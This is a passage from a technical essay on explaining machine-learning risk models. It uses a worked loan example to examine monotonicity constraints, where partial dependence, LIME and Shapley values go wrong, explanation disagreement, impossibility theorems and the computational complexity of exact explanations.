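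With ordinary ReLU units, however, this constraint is too restrictive. A ReLU is flat and then rises, and adding or stacking such units with non-negative weights can only produce curves that never become less steep. The network could not learn that the first missed payment raises risk a lot and the sixth very little. Developers therefore often used S-shaped units, which level off at both ends, but these can make training very slow.

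Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU-like units can work in monotonic networks after all. They prove that a network with three hidden layers that alternate between ReLUs and their mirror image, −ReLU(−x), which rises until x reaches zero and then stays flat, can match any increasing function at any finite set of points. Ordinary ReLUs with only non-positive weights can also approximate any increasing function, because the negative signs have the same effect as the mirror images.

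A lattice instead stores a value at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. Its output never decreases as an input rises if no stored value falls between neighbouring corners in that direction. The eight predictions of the loan model form a small lattice, and a monotonicity constraint on utilisation requires four comparisons. A single lattice for 20 inputs would need at least 2²⁰ corners, about a million, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

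A developer can also leave the weights free and add a penalty to the training objective wherever the slope has the wrong sign. This is easy to do, but the penalty usually applies only at the training cases, so the network may still violate the constraint elsewhere. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) searches for such violations after training. It describes each ReLU by linear conditions and a variable for whether it is on or off, then uses standard optimisation software to look for two cases between which the prediction moves the wrong way. If an exhaustive search finds none, the network is certified as monotonic. Sartor and colleagues warn that such searches can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

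### The cost in accuracy

Petr Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (December 2025) provides the most detailed evidence for credit. Koklev trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost with and without constraints on five public data sets, and tuned both versions over the same settings. He constrained only inputs with a clear expected direction. The table gives the average loss in performance across the three programs, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score. An increase in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counts as a loss.

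| Data | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Constraints barely reduced performance on the two large data sets. Koklev suggests that the loss depends on the number of constrained inputs relative to the amount of data, which fits the Polish result. But only one data set has both many constraints and few cases, so this is a plausible guess. The German result adds little evidence, because with 300 test cases the confidence interval for XGBoost runs from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%.

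Measuring only AUC would have missed most of the damage in the Polish data. A lender that only ranks applicants might accept a 2.4% loss of AUC, but one that uses the predicted probabilities to set prices or capital reserves should worry more about the 12.9%.

Koklev also reversed every constraint, for example by forcing risk to rise with income. XGBoost's average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and reached 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit. On the Polish data, the reversed constraints reduced AUC only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly correct ones, which suggests that some of the 41 financial ratios may not have a simple direction.

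### What a constraint leaves unsolved

Suppose a developer constrains the loan model so that high utilisation can never lower its prediction, the data follow the original formula, and all eight groups are equally large. For applicants with a short history and a recent enquiry, the original model predicts 33.2% without high utilisation and 26.9% with it. The best predictions that satisfy the constraint are 30.0% for both groups, which is the average of the original two.

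The effect of high utilisation on the log-odds is now 0 for these applicants instead of −0.3. It is unchanged for everyone else, so it still varies across applicants, from 0 to 2.2. The coefficient of the three-way interaction shrinks only from −2.5 to −2.2. A lender can now truthfully tell every applicant that high utilisation never lowers predicted risk, but still cannot say how much it raises that risk without knowing the other inputs.

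A constraint does not recover a missing effect. If the pneumonia model is not allowed to lower the predicted risk for asthma, the best it can usually do is set the effect to zero. Patients with asthma would then get the same prediction as similar patients without it, although asthma makes the risk much higher without intensive care. The model might also learn part of the old pattern through related inputs, such as wheezing.

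### Requiring one input to matter more than another

Ordinary monotonicity compares different values of the same input. Pairwise monotonicity compares two inputs, for example by requiring that a payment 90 days late raises predicted risk at least as much as one 30 days late. If x is the more serious input and y the less serious one, the condition is

f(x + c, y) ≥ f(x, y + c)

for any increase c. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish a strong version, which applies at all values of x and y, from a weak one, which applies only where x and y are equal. They would use the strong version for felonies and misdemeanours in a model of reoffending, because one more felony is always worse than one more misdemeanour. The weak version suits recent and older missed payments, since a first old one may matter more than a fifth recent one. *Can I Trust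 the Explanations?* (2023) gives a similar example from university admissions. Even if maths counts for more, a student with strong maths and very weak verbal scores may gain more by improving the verbal score.

Chen and Ye trained an additive neural network on Give Me Some Credit, with constraints on each input and the weak pairwise condition. It contains these contributions to the log-odds of default:

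| Number of late payments | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90 or more days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one late payment of each kind has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If she waits another month before paying the most recent one, it moves from the first group to the second, and her total becomes 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. Her predicted risk falls because she paid later, even though the model is increasing in every input.

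No additive model can fix this if the effect of the more serious input levels off completely. Where another 60-day delay adds nothing, the strong condition requires that another 30-day delay also adds nothing. Without interactions, the effect of a 30-day delay doesn't depend on the number of 60-day delays, so it would have to be zero everywhere. Chen and Ye therefore put the three counts into one joint function. In their model, the borrower's total rises from 3.1 to 3.2 if she pays later. A sensible rule about the order of two effects can require an interaction, which makes the model harder to explain.

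The change did not reduce accuracy. The AUC was 80.2% with the joint function, 80.0% with the additive model under the weak condition, and 79.5% with an unconstrained network. However, Chen and Ye enforce the conditions with penalties on a grid of points, and they note that no method was available to certify all three types of monotonicity.

### Real structure that a constraint removes

The main objection to constraints is that they also remove real reversals. XGBoost's documentation shows this with simulated data in which the outcome generally rises with one input but oscillates around that trend. An unconstrained model reproduces the oscillation, while a constrained one keeps only the general trend.

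The error can be large, as in the loan model. If the developer constrains the prediction never to fall when any of the three inputs rises, applicants with all three flags can no longer have a lower prediction than applicants with only high utilisation and a short history. The original predictions are 26.9% for the first group and 73.1% for the second, and the best constrained prediction is 50% for both. If the original formula is right, the lender now overestimates the first group's risk and underestimates the second's, each by about 23 percentage points, and a plot of the constrained model would not reveal these errors.

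Constraints can hide evidence about treatment in the same way. If a model's predicted risk cannot fall as creatinine rises, it would show a plateau where Lengerich and colleagues found a fall, and a reader would not think to ask what doctors do differently for the sickest patients.

Training an unconstrained model first avoids much of this. Koklev recommends plotting its curves before choosing constraints, then comparing them with the constrained curves. In his data, the constraints removed small dips in the effect of repayment delays in Taiwan and of credit scores at Lending Club. In his slides, Caruana likewise proposes a monotonicity constraint to fix the fall in pneumonia risk after age 100. That constraint is easy to defend because few patients are that old and there is a strong reason to expect risk not to fall. Removing the fall in risk at high creatinine levels is harder to defend,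 because it appears in several large data sets and coincides with a known change in treatment.

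## What common explanation methods leave out

People usually look for reversals by plotting a model's curves, but most plots average over many cases, which can hide a reversal that affects only some of them. The loan model with interactions is a good test because we know the true effects from its formula. High utilisation (A) adds 1.0 to the log-odds of default for applicants with a long history. For applicants with a short history (B), it adds 2.2 if they have no recent enquiry (C) and subtracts 0.3 if they have one. As before, the three flags are independent, and each is 1 for half of all applicants. Effects are in log-odds unless given as a percentage.

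### Partial dependence and ICE curves

Partial dependence, the building block of the H-statistic, sets an input to one value for every applicant and averages the predictions. The average log-odds is −1.35 with A at 0 and −0.375 with A at 1, so A has an effect of 0.975, compared with 1.0 in the original additive loan model. A reviewer who compared the two plots would see nearly the same line, although one model contains a reversal and the other has no interactions. The effects are also close when measured in probabilities, with an average rise of 19.5 percentage points in one model and 20.2 in the other.

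Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same calculation without the averaging, so the plot has one line per applicant. Here the lines form four groups. Two rise by 1.0, one rises by 2.2 and one falls by 0.3. The reversal is visible, but the plot doesn't show which applicants have the falling lines. An analyst can look for them by colouring the lines by another input. Colouring by credit history would still leave a short-history group with lines going both ways, because the reversal depends on two other inputs. In a model with 20 inputs, there are 171 pairs of other inputs to try.

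Some interactions do not appear in an averaged plot. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, trained a neural network on a simulated formula that included the product x₁x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any fixed x₁, the product averages to zero over x₂, so the plots for these two inputs looked as they would have without it.

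Correlated inputs cause a different error. In data on bicycle rentals, the same researchers doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, and retrained the network. A bump then appeared in the explanation for temperature, but also in the one for "feeling temperature", which the researchers had not used to alter the data. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.988.

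### Additive surrogates

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the predictions of a complicated one. The best additive imitation of the loan model, by least squares, is

z ≈ −1.675 + 0.975A + 0.775B − 0.125C

With independent inputs, these coefficients equal the partial dependence effects. A recent enquiry (C) adds 0.5 for most applicants and subtracts 2.0 for the rest. Its coefficient of −0.125, which implies that an enquiry slightly lowers risk, is not close to the effect for any applicant.

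The surrogate reproduces 57% of the variance in the log-odds. Its errors are largest for applicants with both A and B. It predicts a default probability of 52% for those without a recent enquiry and 49% for those with one, whereas the model predicts 73% and 27%. A lender who checked only the overall fit would not see that the surrogate gives these two groups almost the same risk.

How much an additive surrogate loses depends on the data. Tan and colleagues compared several explanations of a neural network by using each as a model and measuring its error on the real outcomes:

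| Model or explanation | Error, bicycle rentals | Error, loan risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 |
| Additive surrogate | 0.98 | 2.35 |
| Surrogate with pairwise interactions | 0.60 | 2.13 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 1.00 | 4.31 |
| Shapley values averaged into curves | 1.02 | 5.10 |
| Individual Shapley values | 0.37 | 1.99 |

On a credit data set from the scoring company FICO, the additive surrogate and the network both had an AUC of 79.4%. The good results for individual Shapley values in the table follow from their definition. These values add up to the prediction they explain, so their sum has to be about as accurate as the network. This accuracy doesn't make them a good guide to what happens when an input changes.

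Tan and colleagues also point out that a model with interactions has no single correct additive explanation. An explanation can ignore an interaction, credit all of it to each input involved, or divide it between them. Their surrogates, partial dependence curves and averaged Shapley values each handled the interactions slightly differently, and the researchers found no basis for ranking one allocation above another.

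### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also fits a linear surrogate, but only to cases near the one it explains. For an applicant with all three flags, it works like this:

1. Create variants of the applicant by switching some flags off.
2. Run the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the applicant.
4. Fit a weighted linear model and report its coefficients.

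If each switched flag cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, the coefficients are +0.36 for A, +0.16 for B and −1.10 for C. If each switched flag cuts the weight to a twentieth, they are −0.12, −0.32 and −1.77. LIME can therefore show that high utilisation lowers this applicant's predicted risk, but only if the analyst chooses a narrow enough neighbourhood. An analyst who used only the wider setting would report the opposite sign.

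With the wider setting, the local model gives the applicant a default probability of 31%, but the loan model's prediction, which it is meant to explain, is 27%. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes this error as the main drawback of a linear local model. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't fully solve this for numerical inputs, because predictions for nearly identical cases hardly vary and a constant fits them well enough.

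Their alternative, Mahé, fits a small neural network to the variants and uses NID to find interactions from its weights. It then adds terms for the strongest interactions to the local model one at a time, training each on the remaining error. They report that it explains local interactions better than earlier methods. However, Mahé freezes the scores of the single inputs before it adds any interactions. If it started from the wider linear fit above, the first level of the explanation would still show +0.36 for utilisation, and a reader who stopped there would get the direction of its effect wrong.

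The same problem occurs with text. Patel and colleagues describe a film review that ends by calling the film "not a bad movie". The model classified the review as positive, but LIME gave both "not" and "bad" strongly negative scores. Removing just one of the two words would make the model classify the review as negative, so each word helps keep this review's rating positive.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution to a problem in game theory in 1953. Several players earn a payout together, and the question is how to divide it. In a model explanation, the inputs are the players and the payout is the difference between the prediction and some baseline. Take the applicant with all three flags again, and use an applicant with none as the baseline. Their log-odds are −1.0 and −2.0, so there is a difference of +1.0 to divide. Switch the flags on one at a time, in each of the six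 possible orders, and record each change:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| A, C, B | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| B, A, C | +2.2 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| B, C, A | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| C, A, B | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, B, A | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| **Average** | **+0.77** | **+0.57** | **−0.33** |

The averages are the Shapley values. Dividing each term in the formula equally among its inputs gives the same values. A gets all of its own 1.0, half of the 1.2 for AB and a third of the −2.5 for ABC.

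High utilisation now has the largest attribution for this applicant. But if she paid down her cards and A became 0, her log-odds would rise from −1.0 to −0.7 and her predicted probability of default from 27% to 33%. Removing the short history instead would raise it to 38%, and removing the recent enquiry would raise it to 73%. No single change lowers her predicted risk, even though two of her three attributions are positive. She would have to change utilisation together with at least one other flag. Removing A and B would lower her risk to 18%, and removing A and C would lower it to 23%. A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal could truthfully report that utilisation has the largest attribution, but acting on that reason alone would raise her predicted risk.

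The arithmetic is correct, but the +0.77 attribution comes mostly from orders in which at least one other flag is still off when A is switched on. Those steps describe applicants who differ from her. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey that applies Shapley values to a random forest for credit default, makes the general point that one value per input cannot support a statement about how the output changes when that input changes.

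The attributions also depend on the baseline. SHAP, the most widely used version, normally compares a case with the average prediction over a set of data. The average log-odds in the loan model is −0.8625, which leaves only −0.1375 to divide, and the attributions become +0.22 for A, +0.12 for B and −0.48 for C. The largest attribution is now for the recent enquiry rather than utilisation, although the applicant and model are the same.

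When inputs are correlated, there is also a choice about how SHAP fills in values for an input it leaves out. It can draw them with or without regard to the remaining inputs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) lists versions that use the correlations in the training data and others that need the user to supply causal knowledge. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that using Shapley values to measure importance creates mathematical problems, and that the solutions add further complications. One known problem is that the version based on correlations can give a large attribution to an input the model doesn't use.

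### Disagreement between methods

All of these methods are in common use, and for the applicant with three flags they give these results:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence or additive surrogate | +0.975 | +0.775 | −0.125 |
| Shapley values, baseline without flags | +0.77 | +0.57 | −0.33 |
| Shapley values, average baseline | +0.22 | +0.12 | −0.48 |
| LIME, wider neighbourhood | +0.36 | +0.16 | −1.10 |
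| LIME, narrower neighbourhood | −0.12 | −0.32 | −1.77 |
| Actual effect of each flag, with the other two on | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

In the additive loan model, every row would be 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, except the Shapley values with an average baseline, which would be half as large. The disagreement in signs and ranking comes entirely from the interactions.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies about how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers could not be compared, so they checked whether the methods gave the same top five or ten inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. One described a loan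 refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. For k = 1, the two sets of Shapley values in the table have a feature agreement of zero, because one ranks A first and the other ranks C first. Across four data sets, six methods and eight models, explanations often disagreed. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

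Part of the disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. Partial dependence describes the average applicant, Shapley values divide a prediction's difference from a baseline among the features, and a narrow LIME fit approximates the effect of small changes to one case. A data scientist who knows which of these the user needs can often choose a method on that basis, but the survey responses suggest that many do not.

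*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer control how much they agree. If this works by making the model more nearly additive, the explanations do improve. But agreement alone is weak evidence that explanations are accurate, because partial dependence and the additive surrogate agree perfectly about the loan model and both miss the reversal.

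### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem goes beyond unlucky examples. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of one function per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

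SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline. Many people prefer such methods for this reason.

Now consider a yes/no question about the model near a particular case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk. A user looks at the attribution and answers. Call the worst-case chance of being right when the true answer is yes the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance when it is no the specificity. The theorem states that

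sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1. In the worst case, then, the attribution is no better than a coin.

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the predicted risk at an applicant's income is 20% and falls as income rises. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal 20% minus the average prediction. If the average is 30%, the attribution is −10 points, and if it is 10%, the attribution is +10 points. A training algorithm can produce either average by changing the curve only at incomes far from hers. The attribution therefore depends on the predictions at other people's incomes, although the question was about hers. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

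This example has no interactions. The theorem relies on the other difference between machine-learned and linear models, which is that a curve can change direction. In the loan example, each input has only two values, too few for a change of direction or for the theorem to apply, so attributions fail because of interactions alone. A model that is both additive and linear avoids both problems, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the standard methods then recover its behaviour exactly. A monotonicity constraint also settles the direction of an input's effect, but then no attribution is needed to find it.

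A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the methods fail. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a, the researchers prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time at the point they examine. They also tested the methods on neural networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image data sets. One task was to tell whether raising an input by up to a tenth of its range increases the output more than lowering it does. The other was to tell whether the output is unusually sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple slopes and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

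Those tests concern small changes, whereas SHAP compares a case with an average that may be far away, so it is fairer to call SHAP a method for a different question than to call it useless. However, people also use it for questions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results. That inference is invalid in general. In the loan model, C has a partial dependence effect of only −0.125, yet a recent enquiry changes every applicant's log-odds by at least 0.5.

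*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make a separate attribution for each input fail. It presents this result as bleaker because it concerns simpler functions. But attributions for groups of inputs can succeed on those functions.

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) propose a residual that measures how much a particular Shapley value leaves out. The loan model's eight predictions can be placed at the corners of a cube, so that switching A on means moving along one of four parallel edges. The changes along these edges are +1.0, +1.0, +2.2 and −0.3. If all four were equal, a single number would describe them perfectly and the residual for A would be zero. The more they differ, the larger the residual. The researchers intend it as a warning against reading too much into the attribution, but it does not show an applicant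 what to do instead.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model enough times to find out. For the applicant with three flags, three extra runs are enough to discover that no single change would help her, and four more cover every other combination. Numerical inputs need more runs. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to a 5% change with more than 90% reliability and no false alarms.

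Changing one input at a time can also miss the effect of changing inputs together. Patel and colleagues describe an applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 90,000, who might still be refused if only one of these figures improved. One-at-a-time changes would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Shapley values attribute part of the result to each input, but the most useful explanation is that the two have to change together.

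### Interaction indices and regions

An interaction index scores sets of inputs as well as single inputs. Patel and colleagues favour the Banzhaf interaction index. For a pair, this is the equally weighted average of the difference of differences over every combination of the other inputs. In the loan model, with no flags as the baseline, the scores are −0.05 for AB, −1.25 for AC, −1.25 for BC and −2.5 for ABC. A reader can see from the large negative scores that the flags partly cancel each other, which was not visible in the single attributions.

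Patel and colleagues prove that this is the only index that meets four conditions. One is symmetry, meaning that the names of the inputs do not matter. Another is monotonicity, which here means that if a set of inputs adds more in one model than in another, whatever the other inputs are, its score must be higher in the first model. But the scores for single inputs need not add up to the prediction. In this example they are the partial dependence effects, 0.975, 0.775 and −0.125, which sum to 1.625, although the applicant's prediction differs from the baseline by 1.0.

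One way to get a complete explanation with nothing above pairs is to keep the three single coefficients and divide the −2.5 equally among the pairs, which gives AB a score of +0.37. AB's Banzhaf score is −0.05 and its coefficient in the formula is +1.2, so the methods give different scores for pairs as well. The open-source package shapiq makes it easy to compare several such indices up to an order the user chooses, but the user still has to decide which one to believe. The number of scores grows quickly with the order, as does the computation needed to calculate them exactly.

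Another approach is to split the cases into regions within which each input has a stable effect, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* proposes. Three regions are enough for the loan model:

| Region | Effect of high utilisation |
|---|---|
| Long credit history | +1.0 |
| Short history, no recent enquiry | +2.2 |
| Short history, recent enquiry | −0.3 |

Within each region the model is additive, so partial dependence, ICE curves and an additive surrogate all give the same correct answer. A loan officer could probably use this explanation more easily than any of the others here. It works well because the example has one dominant interaction. A model with many overlapping interactions would need many more regions, each with less data.

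### How many interacting variables people can follow

Even a complete and correct list of interactions is useful only if someone can understand it. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues, tested how well people could interpret interactions, using 30 academics who were used to reading data of this kind. Participants saw bar graphs of invented interactions involving two to five variables and had to complete a written description of them. In the main comparisons, the researchers kept the number of bars the same, for example by pairing two two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, so that the harder problems did not contain more to read.

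Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five variables. *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) quotes one participant as saying of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back". In the same piece, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task and make the wrong decision as a result.

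The three-way interaction in the loan model is within this limit, but a single path in an XGBoost model with default settings can involve six inputs, which exceeds it. People can stretch the limit by treating several things as one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg as one step. The experiment used unfamiliar problems to prevent such grouping. An experienced underwriter might well think of a short history plus a recent enquiry as one familiar type of borrower, leaving utilisation as only the second thing to consider. However, the participants saw one problem at a time, whereas a trained model can contain hundreds of interactions, each simple enough by itself.

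Tan and colleagues tested whole explanations on 50 people, all of them doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. Each saw one explanation of the neural network for bicycle rentals and answered six questions about it:

| Explanation | Error of the explanation | Ranked top two inputs correctly | Worked out the effect of a temperature change | Average minutes |
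|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive curves, 5 inputs | 1.07 | 75% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Decision tree, depth 4 | 1.16 | 58% | 25% | 17.5 |
| Additive curves, 2 inputs | 1.14 | 100% | 14% | 7.2 |
| Decision tree, depth 2 | 1.30 | 86% | 100% | 6.2 |
| Linear model, 2 inputs | 1.54 | 83% | 83% | 5.2 |
| Five overlapping rules | 1.47 | 0% | 0% | 14.9 |

Three-quarters of the people who saw the five additive curves noticed that demand peaks in the morning and late afternoon. Nobody who saw the depth-4 tree did, though it used the same five inputs. A third of the people who saw the curves also spotted an error in the data, compared with 8% of those who saw the tree. The tree and the linear model were best for calculating the effect of a change, but they were less accurate. Everyone who saw the linear model described demand as simply rising through the day.

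The researchers conclude that practitioners can use additive explanations better, even though explanations with interactions tend to be more accurate. The evidence for this is thin. Each group had only about six to twelve people, and the correct ranking of inputs came from the explanations themselves, so the study measured how well people read an explanation rather than whether they understood the network. Even the most accurate explanation had almost three times the network's error of 0.38. The questions also favoured additive curves, since most of them concerned one input at a time or a ranking of all the inputs. Only the temperature question fixed a second input, setting the time at 11 o'clock. On that question, 33% of people answered correctly with the five additive curves and 25% with the depth-4 tree, a difference of about one person.

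## Why exact explanations become hard to compute

Instead of relying on an attribution or a surrogate, a lender can ask questions that have exact answers. Suppose it refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is 25% or more. In the loan model with interactions, the lender then refuses every applicant with high utilisation (A), and also anyone with both a short history (B) and a recent enquiry (C). For the applicant with all three flags, there are three natural questions:

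- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the refusal, whatever the other inputs are? Researchers call any set with this guarantee a sufficient reason. A alone is one, because no applicant with high utilisation has a prediction below 26.9%. B and C together are another, but that set is larger.
- What is the smallest change that reverses the refusal? She has to change two inputs, A and either B or C. Inputs whose change can reverse a decision form a contrastive reason.
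- What are the Shapley values of the decision? If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, averaging over the six orders gives 0.67 for A and 0.17 each for B and C. C had a negative Shapley value for the log-odds, but it helps to cause the refusal.

With three yes/no inputs, anyone can answer these questions from a table of eight predictions. Each extra input doubles the table, so 100 inputs need about 10³⁰ rows. For large models, an exact answer is practical only if a program can find it without going through the whole table.

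### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists consider a program fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They call this polynomial time, and they sort the problems that seem to need longer into classes.

NP contains the yes/no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. "Can changing at most three inputs reverse this refusal?" is in NP because a single run of the model tests any proposed change. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer is quick to check. "Does this set of inputs guarantee the decision?" is in coNP because one counterexample shows that it does not.

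Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. The task is to decide whether there is a small set of inputs whose values guarantee the same decision however the other inputs are filled in. Even checking a proposed set means solving a coNP problem. Problems of the form "there is … such that for every …" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

#P contains counting problems, such as how many combinations of the remaining inputs lead to a refusal. Counting is at least as hard as finding out whether there is any such combination, and researchers widely believe it to be harder than the second level.

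It is no longer safe to assume that NP-hard problems take exponential time, as many texts do. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in a time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This is slower than exponential growth but faster than any fixed power of n, so the algorithm does not show that NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

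### Linear models, trees and networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare types of model. They count one type as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into a lower class for the first type. They use this comparison to test common beliefs about which models are easy to explain, and do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability.

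For a linear model, sorting the inputs by the size of their effects answers the first two questions. The additive loan model refuses exactly the same applicants at the 25% cut-off, which is −1.10 in log-odds. The applicant with all three flags scores 0.3, or 1.40 above the cut-off. If utilisation stays fixed, removing the other two flags lowers her score by at most 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so utilisation alone guarantees the refusal. To reverse the refusal, a program removes the largest effects first. Removing the largest lowers her score by only 1.0, but removing the two largest lowers it by 1.8, so the smallest sufficient change involves two inputs. With interactions, no such ranking exists, because the effect of removing one flag depends on which others remain.

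For a single decision tree, the smallest change is also easy to find. The program works up from the leaves and records at each split how many inputs would have to change to reach the opposite decision. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, however, is NP-complete even for one tree. Each leaf with the opposite decision conflicts with the applicant's data on at least one input, and the explanation must include at least one conflicting input for every such leaf. Choosing the fewest inputs that meet this condition is a classic hard problem.

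Every question was at least as hard to answer for neural networks as for the other models. Barceló and colleagues also found that the smallest change to an input that alters the output is harder to find for a network with 36 layers than for one with six. This result depends on a further assumption about complexity classes and on limits to the precision of the weights.

### Ensembles

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to ensembles whose members vote on a decision. The table combines its results with those for networks. "Fast" means polynomial time, and the Shapley values are for the decision, assuming independent inputs.

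| Question | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a given set guarantee the decision? | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | Fast | NP-complete | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Second level | Fast | Second level | Second level |
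| Share of combinations that keep the decision | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | Fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Exact explanations remain hard to compute even when each tree is small. A tree with three tests can check a clause such as "the history is short, or the enquiry is recent, or the income is low", and vote yes if it holds. An ensemble can combine 100 such trees, one per clause, with 99 trees that always vote no. The majority then votes yes only if all 100 clauses hold, and finding out whether any applicant satisfies them all is 3-SAT. The difficulty comes from the vote, which can combine many simple trees into an arbitrarily complicated condition.

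Two linear models are enough to make most of the questions hard. Suppose one outputs yes if a weighted sum of the inputs is at least 1,000,000, and the other if the same sum is at most 1,000,000. Both output yes only if the sum is exactly 1,000,000, and finding numbers that add up to an exact target is NP-complete. The proof of second-level hardness for the smallest sufficient reason needs five linear models. These constructions need weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can list all the reachable sums, so two ordinary scorecards are unlikely to cause this problem.

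Most exact explanations remain manageable to compute for a small number of trees. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations of leaves, and the decision is constant within each combination. For a fixed k, we can answer every question in the table in polynomial time by checking all the combinations, except for finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations, but ten have up to about 10¹⁸, so this approach is little help with a boosted model of 500 trees.

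Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones if exact explanations matter. This conflicts with the usual practice of keeping trees shallow to limit interactions. A few deep trees are easier for a computer to analyse, but their paths may combine more inputs than a person can follow.

### Additive models

Sorting also works for many additive models. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show that if each input has few possible values, a program can find the highest and lowest point of every curve, rank the inputs by how far each could move the score, and proceed as for a linear model. It can then compute smallest sufficient reasons and smallest changes quickly, even if a neural network produces each curve.

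With continuous inputs, whether an exact explanation can be computed quickly depends on the type of curve. Splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, still allow a fast solution. Neural networks do not, because even the curve of a network with one input can bend so often that its lowest point is hard to find. The paper reports the same difficulty for curves made of boosted trees, but this result should not apply to trees that compare an input with thresholds, because a program can check every step of their sum. Grouping an input into intervals before training also removes the difficulty, for any type of curve.

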